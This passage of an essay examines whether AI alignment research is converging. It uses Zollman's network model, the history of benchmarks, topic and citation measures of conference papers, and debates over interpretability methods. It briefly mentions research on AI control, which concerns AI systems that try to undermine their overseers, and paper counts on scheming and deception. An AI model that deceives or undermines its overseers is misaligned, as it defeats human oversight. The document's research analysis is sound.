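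Experiments have still narrowed the options. In the 1960s John Bell worked out how measurements on pairs of linked particles could test a whole class of theories at once, those in which particles have definite properties before they are measured and respond only to their immediate surroundings. Experimenters made the measurements and ruled out all of these theories. But physicists disagree about what this result means. In the Austrian poll, 52% took it to mean that unperformed measurements have no results, compared with 3% in the German poll. Norsen and Nelson found this disagreement more surprising than the one over interpretations, because it is partly about which assumptions a mathematical theorem needs. An alignment experiment could similarly rule out some combinations of views without bringing the remaining ones any closer together.

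### Zollman's model of early agreement

Scientists can also agree too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used a computer model of a research community to study how this might happen. He found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results (*The communication structure of epistemic communities*, 2007).

Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with an example about doctors. An old drug works 50% of the time, and everyone knows this. A new drug works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, and nobody knows which. (The true figure is 50.1%, so the new drug is better.) Each doctor starts with a random credence, meaning the probability they give to the new drug being the better one. In every round, each doctor treats 1,000 patients with whichever drug they currently prefer. They then look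 at their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, and update their credence by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For results from the new drug, the rule amounts to

new odds = old odds × (0.501 / 0.499)^(successes − failures)

Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.51 that a new drug is better than the old one. She tries it on 1,000 patients and it works for 490. There were 20 more failures than successes, so her odds fall by about 8%, her credence drops to 0.49, and she goes back to the old drug. Results at least this bad occur about a quarter of the time even though the new drug is better.

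A doctor who prescribes the old drug learns nothing about the new one, so only colleagues who still prescribe the new drug can correct her. If all the doctors see one another's results, an unlucky round can push everyone's credence below 0.5. Then nobody collects the evidence that would change their minds, and the mistake is permanent. In a ring, where each doctor hears from only two neighbours, an unlucky round affects fewer doctors. The others keep testing the new drug, and their results can persuade their neighbours to return to it. Zollman compared rings with fully connected groups of up to ten people, and also tried every possible network of six. Groups with more connections agreed faster but were wrong more often.

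In a later version of the model, the scientists started out uncertain about both methods, and the result was the same. Stubbornness protected a group as well as isolation did, because people with extreme starting beliefs didn't abandon a method after one bad result. But groups that were both stubborn and isolated often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. A community therefore does best if its disagreements last for a while and then end.

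Zollman's historical example is the peptic ulcer. Two bacteriologists proposed in 1875 that bacteria cause ulcers, and the rival theory, that stomach acid causes them, appeared at about the same time. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Few people studied stomach bacteria for the next twenty years. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success, but he couldn't publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him. In 1979 Robin Warren saw the bacteria with a different stain. His colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution containing them, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Warren and Marshall shared a Nobel Prize in 2005. In Zollman's account,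 nobody had acted unreasonably, but a careful study had persuaded too many people at once.

Later research suggests that scientists had given up on the bacterial theory before Palmer published. If so, the wide circulation of his paper didn't cause this, and clear historical examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find.

Even within the model, the effect holds only in a narrow range of settings. Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model at least 10,000 times for each combination of settings they tried. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 doctors and a new drug that worked the original 50.1% of the time, the fully connected group chose the better drug in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring chose it in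 every run but took 1,977 rounds.

Isolation therefore helps only when the group is small, data are scarce and the options are nearly equal. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than ignoring good data. Some researchers can keep testing the less promising method while reading everyone's results, or a field can demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory. But Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that maintaining diversity does harm when it stops a community from agreeing quickly on a theory that works.

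Far more than ten people work on alignment, which makes Zollman's effect less likely. But the doctors in his model can observe the outcome they care about, whether patients recover, while alignment researchers cannot yet test the later systems that worry them most. If a method works now but will fail later, everyone could converge on it even without bad luck, and sharing less information would not prevent this.

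### How benchmarks united machine learning

In machine learning, a funder set out to create a shared standard. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reconstructs the history from 45 interviews, archives and about 90,000 papers.

From the 1950s to the 1980s, AI researchers belonged to schools built around a few leaders. John McCarthy wanted machines to reason using formal logic. Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together, while Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to copy how people solve problems. Frank Rosenblatt built networks of artificial neurons. These schools had no common standard for deciding who was ahead. McCarthy said, "We tend to have these separate empires." Their main funder, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, gave large grants to leading figures with few conditions. Some of its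 programme managers couldn't assess the work and relied on signs such as how nervous a speaker seemed.

By the late 1980s the results had been disappointing and funding was shrinking. Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, had proposed a different system in 1985. Teams would compete to transcribe speech from recordings that were new to their programs. The most accurate team would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. A test with a fixed task, a dataset and a score is called a benchmark.

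The first contest, in 1987, was between a system that followed rules written by experts and a statistical model of a kind that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly. The next year five more teams took part, and it beat the rule-based system decisively. The scoring was crude because it ignored grammar and meaning, but in two years it settled a question that the schools had been unable to resolve by argument.

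For the next 25 years researchers agreed on how to measure performance but not on which methods would perform best. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were each popular at times. Besides accuracy, many researchers valued methods that needed little data or that people could understand.

This variety declined after the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs label photographs. A neural network called AlexNet had an error rate more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. Its design was nearly identical to a 1989 network's, but its makers trained it on graphics chips and gave it 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000. Publications on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, then multiplied, while those on the other methods stayed level and so became a smaller share of a fast-growing field. Koch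 and Peterson call the result a "monoculture".

They credit benchmarks with much of the field's speed, because researchers could tell at once whether an idea had worked and newcomers knew what to aim for. Neural networks were out of favour in the early 2000s, and Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, recalls in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that there was "a lot of stigma" around deep learning. He thinks that without the ImageNet benchmark the field might have taken many more years to accept it, or might still not have done so. The method existed because a small group had kept working on it while it was unfashionable, and a shared test then brought it to the rest of the field's attention.

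However, Koch and Peterson list what the field gave up. Methods that use less data and electricity lost ground, as did methods whose reasoning people can follow. Since deep learning needs enormous amounts of data and computing power, large technology companies took over from universities and government in deciding what the field works on. Benchmarks also reward caution, because the safest way to get a top score is to slightly change the method that already holds it. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related paper, adds that deep learning and benchmarks reinforced each other, because outsiders find it hard to judge an opaque system except by its score.

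Scores can mislead. *Position* (2026), which urges the field to value ideas above scores, cites evidence that the winner often depends on which test set the organisers chose, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported improvement.

The gains are easier to measure than the losses, because nobody knows what the other methods would have achieved with the same investment. Koch and Peterson consider it unanswerable whether a monoculture produces knowledge better than open-ended research does. DARPA's system would also be less reliable if alignment researchers copied it. The agency wanted accurate transcripts, so a high score meant success, but a model that behaves well on an alignment benchmark might behave well only in situations that resemble it.

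### Should alignment researchers want to converge soon?

The main argument for convergence is that researchers who use the same tests and techniques can check one another's work and build on it, and newcomers become useful sooner. The main argument against it is that the field may settle on the wrong approach and leave the right one without people or money.

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth argues that this has largely happened, and that most alignment researchers are searching "under the streetlight", like someone who looks for lost keys where the light is good instead of where they dropped them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used the same comparison in 2017 against critics who wanted more theory in deep learning. He said that researchers who stick to methods they can prove things about, when other methods work better, are looking for their keys under the street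 light. Since either side can use the comparison, it doesn't help to decide which research directions are right.

AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research and has surveyed people in the field, made a more explicit case for variety in December 2023. It argued that researchers have explored only a small part of a vast range of possible approaches, and that the popular agendas might be "local maxima", better than anything similar but worse than something quite different. It listed ten neglected ideas. One was to work out how the brain produces empathy and other social behaviour and build AI systems on the same principles. Another was to use advanced AI to develop brain-computer interfaces that would make human alignment researchers more capable.

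It supported this with a simple calculation. If there are 100 neglected approaches and each has an independent 1% chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one of them is crucial is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The probability that at least one approach works depends heavily on the assumptions. If each of the 100 approaches had a 0.1% chance, it would be under 10%. The chances also may not be independent. If there is a 50% chance that any unconventional approach can work, and each of the 100 has a 2% chance if so and no chance if not, the average is still 1%, but the probability that at least one works falls to about 43%. The calculation also leaves out the effect of spreading people thinly. If 100 researchers take one idea each, the crucial idea may be among them but not get enough work to succeed.

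Commenters on the proposal objected that some approaches are neglected for good reason, and said AE Studio should also consider how much harm each idea could do. AE Studio had already conceded that brain-computer interfaces could also make malicious people more competent. It still holds the general view, and its website says talent and funding concentrate on "a handful of consensus agendas".

As a compromise, alignment researchers could share tests but use different methods, as machine learning researchers did before 2012. This would give the field some of the benefits of pooled effort. It would work less well for agent foundations, whose results may have no bearing on any test of present systems.

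A common objection to variety is that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, a project that needs decades will not finish, so researchers should concentrate on methods they can use soon. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) disagrees in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, arguing that people could hand an unfinished research agenda to future AI systems, which might complete it much faster. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement about what to study. He thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, which seem unlikely to be useful soon.

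In a comment on the post, Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful. Deep theory takes time away from testing existing models or working on policy, and a mistaken theory could mislead the AI systems that inherit it. He also suspected that theorists like the argument because it justifies the work they already do.

Even if the factor of ten is right, it doesn't follow that everyone should work on the same few agendas, because the hundredth person on a popular agenda probably adds less than the first person on a neglected one. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* argues that someone who believes no approach can help in the near term should work on longer projects however soon they expect a catastrophe, because only those projects have any chance of helping. So the argument from short timelines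 works only for people who think at least one of today's approaches could succeed, and many of those who want more variety doubt that any could.

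## What do the publications of alignment researchers show?

Alignment researchers' publications are evidence of how much they agree. A paper shows what its authors worked on, whom they worked with, what they had read and which words they used. People who study science have turned each of these into a measure.

### Measuring topics, camps and vocabulary

The simplest measure is for topics. It requires sorting a field's papers into topics, squaring each topic's share of the papers and adding up the squares:

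concentration index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If every paper is about the same topic, the index is 1. If four topics each have a quarter of the papers, it is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Squaring the shares gives most of the weight to the big topics, so if one topic has 85% of the papers and three others have 5% each, the index is 0.73. Dividing one by the index gives the effective number of topics, which is the number of equally popular topics that would produce the same index. That number is 4 for the even split and about 1.4 for the uneven one.

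This index doesn't reveal whether people working on different topics read one another. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation*, used citations for that. Their method takes the papers on a disputed question and looks for communities, meaning groups of papers that mostly cite each other. A number called modularity expresses how sharply the communities are divided:

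modularity = share of links inside communities − share expected by chance

Suppose a literature has two equally large camps, and 90% of citations stay inside a camp. Random citations would stay inside a camp half the time, so the modularity is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. Shwed and Bearman argue that such divisions become less important to the network's structure as scientists reach consensus.

One of Shwed and Bearman's test cases was research on smoking in the 1950s. *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, their later paper (2012), describes this literature as stagnating in a cycle around old questions. Climate research followed what they call a spiral, in which recent answers quickly raised new questions in new areas. The literature on autism and vaccines was flat, because scientists were responding to irrelevant criticism from outside. A large, active literature can therefore be a sign of either progress or a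 repeated return to old questions.

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, objected that the method counts every citation as friendly and treats a missing citation as disagreement. Shwed and Bearman replied that separating friendly citations from hostile ones would take expert judgement, and that they wanted a measure that didn't depend on experts, who may be biased. The objection still matters for alignment, because a citation network could show optimists and pessimists as one community if they often cite each other to disagree.

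Studies of other fields show that changes in modularity need careful interpretation. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* reports that modularity fell from above 0.7 to below 0.4 during the 1990s and 2000s in the literature on the journal impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. A standard textbook appeared around the same time, which supports the view that the subject had settled. But *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found that HIV/AIDS research became more divided between 1988 and 2008, although the field was advancing rapidly. That trend broke in the late 1990s, when modularity dropped sharply in both journals examined, just after discipline-like labels appeared on their articles. Modularity also rises with the number of camps. With ten equal camps instead of two in the example above, the same 90% would give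 a modularity of 0.8.

The third measure concerns vocabulary. Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, reasoned that researchers who share questions and methods will also concentrate on the same words. They scored a discipline's titles and abstracts with

consensus = 1 − H / log V

where V is the number of different words and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the text is spread across them. (To get H, multiply each word's share of the text by the logarithm of that share, add up the results and reverse the sign.) If authors use every word equally often, H equals log V and the score is 0. If there are only four words, and one makes up 70% of the text and the others 10% each, the score is about 0.32.

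Evans and colleagues applied this to 167,959 articles in eight disciplines, published between 1991 and 2011. The natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences, and economics and psychology scored higher than sociology and political science. This order roughly matches how academics rank the disciplines from "hard" to "soft". The natural sciences also replaced more of their vocabulary from one three-year period to the next, while their most common words changed less. Evans and colleagues take this as a sign of rapid discovery around a stable core. Among the social sciences, however, economics and psychology had less turnover than sociology and political science.

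A similar score for alignment would need careful interpretation because the field is growing so fast. Evans and colleagues describe an earlier index, based on how quickly citations go out of date, that seemed to separate hard sciences from soft ones but reflected how fast each literature was growing. The vocabulary score has a related weakness because a larger body of text contains more rare words, which tends to raise the score even if nobody writes differently. Similar vocabulary also doesn't imply agreement, since two researchers can both use the word "deception" often but disagree about whether any existing system is capable of it.

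### Ten conferences over six years

The most detailed recent count of topics is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which examines whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, Silva and Oduro expected that it would not. They found that 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race in their abstracts and that none name Black or African-diaspora communities. To do this, they classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and their classification can also be used to look for convergence.

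Their narrow definition of safety covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. They chose it because it resembles the definition in AI companies' safety policies. They classify work on making an ordinary image classifier more robust as reliability, and research on discrimination or privacy as ethics. Interpretability research counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if it uses a toy model.

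A language model sorted the papers in two stages, using their titles and abstracts. It first classified every paper into one of four classes, leaning towards keeping doubtful cases, which left 3,172 candidate safety papers. A newer version of the model then reassessed each candidate with longer instructions. It dropped papers in which safety was only a minor topic and assigned each of the remaining 2,182 a main subdomain, such as interpretability or red-teaming.

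Silva and Oduro then had a model from a different developer repeat the work on samples. They report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two coders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.89 for whether to keep a paper in the first stage and 0.83 for the paper's broad group, the label that matters most here. It was 0.46 for whether safety was central enough to a paper to keep it. The two models agreed on that for 85% of papers, but most candidates pass this test, so the models would often agree by chance.

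One author also judged the 131 cases on which the two models disagreed, and sided with the original labels in 96. In the first stage, the author sided with them in 12 of 30 cases, and in the other 18 the original model had kept a paper it should have dropped. The second stage exists partly to remove such papers. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistakes the models share are still in the data.

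Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Although the conferences were also growing, safety's share of all their papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which used a language model to cluster AI papers by meaning, found that safety and robustness had the steepest growth of any topic. By 2025, more than 200 papers a year were about preference alignment, which trains models on people's choices between answers.

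The rising number of safety papers shows that more AI researchers are taking up safety as a subject, but it doesn't show that safety researchers are converging on a shared paradigm.

### How many topics does the field have?

Silva and Oduro sort their safety papers into seven groups, which is enough to work out the concentration index.

| Group | Papers | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
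| Interpretability and understanding | 779 | 0.357 | 0.127 |
| Robustness, defence and systemic control | 549 | 0.252 | 0.063 |
| Capability control and unlearning | 398 | 0.182 | 0.033 |
| Threat modelling, elicitation and evaluations | 259 | 0.119 | 0.014 |
| Scalable oversight and value learning | 132 | 0.060 | 0.004 |
| Agent foundations and alignment theory | 37 | 0.017 | 0.0003 |
| Technical governance and policy | 28 | 0.013 | 0.0002 |
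| Total | 2,182 | 1 | 0.242 |

The index is about 0.24, so the effective number of topics is about 4.1. Interpretability accounts for more than half of the index. Some group names are misleading. For example, all 398 papers under "capability control and unlearning" have alignment training as their main subdomain.

Silva and Oduro also divide the seven groups into nineteen subdomains. The index for the subdomains is about 0.20, which is equivalent to 4.9 effective topics. Nearly tripling the number of categories adds less than one effective topic because the new divisions are so uneven. Interpretability accounts for 761 of the 779 papers in its group, and eight of the nineteen subdomains have fewer than fifteen papers each.

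Dividing the topics differently would have changed the result much more. Splitting interpretability into four equal parts, perhaps by technique, would raise the effective number of topics from 4.9 to about 8.9, even though nobody had changed what they work on. The figure of "about five topics" therefore depends partly on Silva and Oduro's list, and the index is useful mainly for comparing two periods under the same list.

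These totals mostly describe the recent past as well. About 85% of the 2,182 papers come from 2024 and 2025.

### Has the field become more concentrated?

Between 2020 and 2025, the share of safety papers on interpretability and understanding fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. The combined share of the three groups of papers on attacking, testing or constraining models rose from 18% to 60%, while the share on agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Silva and Oduro link the change to the spread of chat models, which brought more red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards.

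When the papers are sorted into four broad classes (understanding models, attacking or constraining them, agent foundations, and everything else), the effective number of topics falls from 2.6 to 2.1. This drop is consistent with convergence on practical work with language models.

With the original seven groups, the result is the opposite. In 2020 one group had more than half of the papers, and the effective number of groups was between 2.6 and 2.8, depending on how papers were divided among the smallest groups. By 2025 it had risen to at least 3.1, even if the 60% was split among its three groups as unevenly as the six-year totals allow. With an even split, it was about 4.4.

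| Effective number of topics | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Four broad classes | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Seven groups | 2.6 to 2.8 | 3.1 to 4.4 |

The same papers show convergence or divergence depending on whether red-teaming and alignment training count as one topic or two. Both concern the behaviour of language models, and a team might do one to improve the other, but finding ways to break a model and designing its training are different problems with different methods. Researchers have to choose the list of topics before seeing the data, because otherwise someone who wants to show that the field is converging could pick one with broader topics.

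The other problem is that the starting year, 2020, had only 34 papers: 19 on interpretability and understanding, 6 on agent foundations, 6 on attacking or constraining models and 3 on everything else. Each paper therefore counts for about three percentage points. If the 34 papers are treated as a random sample of the work that conferences might have accepted that year, the 95% confidence interval is 39% to 71% for interpretability and 8% to 34% for agent foundations. Silva and Oduro mark years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable. The 160 papers from 2023 would be a firmer baseline, but they would leave a trend of only two years.

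A topic's share of papers can also fall while its number of papers grows. Agent foundations had about 8 papers (0.6% of 1,282), slightly more than the 6 of 2020, although Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared". Interpretability lost over 20 percentage points while growing from 19 papers to about 417. These shares fell because far more people arrived to work on other topics, not because researchers abandoned these two. The newcomers may never have considered agent foundations, whereas in the episodes Kuhn describes, a new achievement draws people away from the older schools.

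### Safety and ethics as separate camps

Many people outside the safety community also say they work on alignment. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two traditions of research on making AI systems respect human values. Safety researchers mostly treat this as a problem of control and worry about powerful future systems, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice and study present harms, such as discrimination.

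Roytburg and Miller started from about 102,000 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers that matched only by accident. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 contained only ethics keywords and 609 contained both. They labelled each author the same way, using the keywords in all of that author's papers.

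Next they drew a network that linked people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In this network, 83.1% of the links joined authors in the same category, significantly more than when they shuffled the category labels at random. When they instead linked papers that shared an author, 71.2% of the links joined papers in the same category. They also found that a chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

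The division is real, but some of the study's evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Its claim that a few people hold the two camps together is based on the finding that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. The figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of this would appear in any network with a few very well-connected people. In addition, 51% of the people in the network had used keywords from both lists, which does not fit well with two sealed communities. That figure probably overstates how many people work in both fields, since one stray keyword may be enough to make an author "mixed".

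Co-authorship measures collaboration, and people can agree without working together or work together without agreeing on everything. Roytburg and Miller used it instead of citations because citations are a noisy sign of influence, but they acknowledge that ideas may pass between people who never write a paper together. Their headline figures also combine all six years, so they show a gap but not whether it is closing.

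Silva and Oduro found that only 63 of their 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three specialised ethics conferences they covered, but about two thirds of the ethics papers appeared alongside safety papers at general machine learning and language conferences. The share of ethics papers at the specialised conferences fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25. Safety and ethics researchers therefore often attend the same events, although they write papers with different people.

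The two studies also show that results depend heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety with papers in their own collection. Silva and Oduro classed only 27.3% of these as safety, with 31.0% in reliability and 32.1% in general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller use an older and broader idea of safety that includes robustness and uncertainty estimates for any kind of model. The two classifications matched much more closely on ethics, where 81.1% of papers were in the same class. The choice between these definitions could make alignment research look far more or less concentrated, even before anyone divides it into topics.

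### The Shallow Review changes its map

It is hard to tell from conference papers which of them belong to the same research programme. The consultancy Arb Research tries to work this out by hand in an annual survey of the field. Its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts about 800 links to papers and posts into roughly 70 research agendas. For many agendas, it lists some of the people involved, the funders, the theory of how the work would help, and criticisms.

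The review groups work into agendas loosely. According to its *Methodology* page, the work in an agenda may share similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Some agendas are tightly organised, while "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models' behaviour through training, is enormous and has no leader. The same person or piece of work can appear under several agendas.

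The review's main division was between "control" and "understanding" in 2024, and between "black-box" and "white-box" work in 2025. Black-box researchers study and change what a model does, largely without examining its internal workings, while white-box research is interpretability. The review had switched from grouping work by its goals to grouping it by its methods. *Methodology* says the reviewers changed the structure "to accommodate shifts in the domain", and that agendas are now less about charismatic individuals and more about types of solution. Evaluations had become so numerous that the reviewers gave them their own top-level section.

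This is weak evidence that alignment researchers increasingly identify themselves by technique, as people in a more settled science tend to do. It is weak because the map reflects the judgement of a small team, who say their taxonomy is specific to one year. They tried having AI build the categories from the papers, but the results weren't good enough to use. The change also makes comparison harder, because if the agendas differ between two years, someone has to re-sort both years under one list to calculate whether work has become more concentrated.

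The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but these counts don't measure the field's growth. *Methodology* puts that growth at only around 20% a year and explains that the reviewers "looked harder".

A topic can have a large share of the research workforce but a smaller share of the papers. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, mostly in AI companies' training teams, compared with 10 to 50 on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. But in Silva and Oduro's count, alignment training is the main subject of only 18% of safety papers. This may be because company staff who train products publish little.

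### Do researchers accept the same kinds of evidence?

Shared methods are harder to count than shared topics, but Silva and Oduro's data allow a rough check. Nearly 94% of the safety papers use automated metrics, such as benchmark scores, while only about 1% study people. This is weak evidence that alignment researchers share methods of their own, because they probably adopted automated metrics from machine learning in general, where benchmarks have been the standard for decades.

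More specialised techniques seem to be used mainly in the subfields where they began. About 820 of the safety papers analyse the inside of a model, and 761 are about interpretability. If most interpretability papers look inside a model, as one would expect, few of the other 1,421 papers do. Many more would if interpretability were becoming a common tool for the whole field, because papers on training and oversight would also use it. Similarly, about 467 papers design attacks, and 422 are about red-teaming.

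*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a small pilot study that directly examined standards of evidence by checking ten alignment papers for five practices. Four of the papers were about training models on human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about interpretability and one about robustness.

| Practice | Papers that followed it |
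|---|---|
| Discussing remaining risks or limitations | 9 of 10 |
| Reporting worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 |
| Transparency about code, data and methods | 1 of 10 |
| Complete reporting of results | 1 of 10 |
| Independent verification of the main claim | 0 of 10 |

The second row is the most relevant to convergence. All four papers on red-teaming and robustness reported worst-case results, and none of the six on human feedback and interpretability did. Navaie concludes that worst-case testing is the practice of a few communities rather than a general one. Someone trained in red-teaming might therefore feel that a paper about training leaves out the most important experiment. But the purpose of red-teaming papers is to find worst cases, so a difference of this kind was likely from the start.

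Navaie puts most weight on the last row, independent verification. With ten papers, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 27.8%, and he argues that the practice cannot be common even at the upper end. But a paper passed this test only if it cited a replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its own central claim, and most papers come out before anyone else has had time to check them. Finding out whether alignment researchers test each other's results would require looking at what other groups published afterwards.

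Navaie coded all ten papers himself, as a trial for a larger study with at least thirty papers and two coders. In a separate audit of eight influential papers, he again found differences between sub-areas. The two red-teaming papers averaged 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2 for inviting and publishing criticism, while the four on human feedback and the one on interpretability all scored 0. A second person scored three of the eight papers and mostly agreed with him. These samples are much too small to describe the field, and neither was designed to show change over time. Like the larger count, though, they suggest that researchers in each sub-area have kept their own idea of a good experiment.

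### What conference papers miss

Silva and Oduro counted only papers from the conferences' main programmes. They left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, as well as the special tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where one might expect many tests of AI behaviour. Roytburg and Miller included some workshop papers but no preprints, partly because peer review is a sign that a community has accepted the work.

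Much alignment research never goes through a conference. Arb Research notes that a large amount of OpenAI's public safety work is now in its system cards, the reports of around 60 pages that the company publishes with new models. Other work appears on company blogs or on the Alignment Forum, a website where many alignment researchers publish and argue. Arb Research searched every post there, but admits that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the kind one can already write a paper about. It left out private documents and chat groups, and outsiders cannot see the research that companies keep to themselves.

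Counts of conference papers can miss much of the work in a branch of the field such as AI control, which is research on getting useful work from an AI system safely even if it is trying to undermine its overseers. Arb Research gives control its own section and says people work on it at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the British government's AI Security Institute and the research group Redwood. Silva and Oduro found two conference papers in six years with control as their main subject, compared with 14 on scheming and deception and 11 on evaluations of dangerous capabilities. They were surprised that research on catastrophic risks made up so little of the safety literature, but much of it may be published outside conferences. Some may also be counted under other headings, such as red-teaming, because each paper could have only one main subdomain.

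The missing work probably has a different mix of topics from the conference papers, because theorists in particular have little reason to send their work to machine learning conferences. As an invented example, if 300 substantial pieces of alignment research had appeared only on forums and company websites in 2025, and 100 of them were about agent foundations, including them would raise that topic's share from 0.6% to nearly 7%. That is still lower than the 2020 share, but the 2020 figure leaves out forum posts too. Combining the counts would also require deciding how many blog posts should count as one paper.

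Neither count covers changes of direction during 2026, including any among interpretability researchers. Silva and Oduro collected papers from 2026 but did not use them, because several conferences had not yet published their proceedings. Arb Research's review stops at the end of November 2025.

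## Have researchers gathered around interpretability?

Interpretability has more conference papers than any other branch of alignment research, and for about two years it had something close to a common method. Its researchers study the same kind of object, a trained network whose internal numbers they can read, copy and change, and they can often test an idea within hours. From 2023, many of them also used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that people can interpret separately.

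Many researchers also shared the ambition of understanding how AI systems work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 of the "tantalizing possibility" that people would do so before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful (Amodei). Researchers call work towards this goal mechanistic interpretability, or reverse engineering, because it resembles taking apart an unfamiliar machine. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers do it (*Reverse engineering*). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) set out what remained unsolved. Its authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many other organisations, so researchers at rival companies and universities had agreed on a list of puzzles, as Kuhn would expect in a mature field.

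### How a sparse autoencoder works

The activity of each layer in a neural network is a list of numbers, one for each neuron. Researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but most seemed not to. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons.

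Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a guide for general readers, gives a toy example with three neurons and three concepts. With "piano" added, there are more concepts than neurons:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chair | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bread | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Piano | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 is active for cats, chairs and pianos, so on its own it tells us little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the neurons' activity into a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activity from that list. In a common version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

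loss = squared rebuilding error + λ × total strength of the active features

λ sets the weight of the second term. If the neurons' activations are (1, 1, 1), the cat, chair and bread features at strength 0.5 each add up to exactly that, and so does the piano feature at strength 1. The second term is 1.5λ for the mixture and λ for the piano, so training favours the piano. If the activations are (1.1, 0.9, 0), the cat feature at strength 1 reconstructs them as (1, 1, 0), with a squared error of 0.02.

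Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. People or other AI systems label each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it. Researchers could also score autoencoders against each other by comparing their rebuilding error at the same level of sparsity. In 2023 Anthropic applied the technique to a small language model with 512 neurons and found features that seemed to have clear meanings, including one for "God". Tens of millions of dollars then went into the field, according to Astral Codex Ten.

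### The negative results

The features looked less clear on closer inspection. Teams that analysed the same model found different features. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God.

A plausible label for a feature is also weak evidence that the feature is real. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The standard analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe the same problem in AI. Sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random settings. They want researchers to treat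 each explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against stated alternatives.

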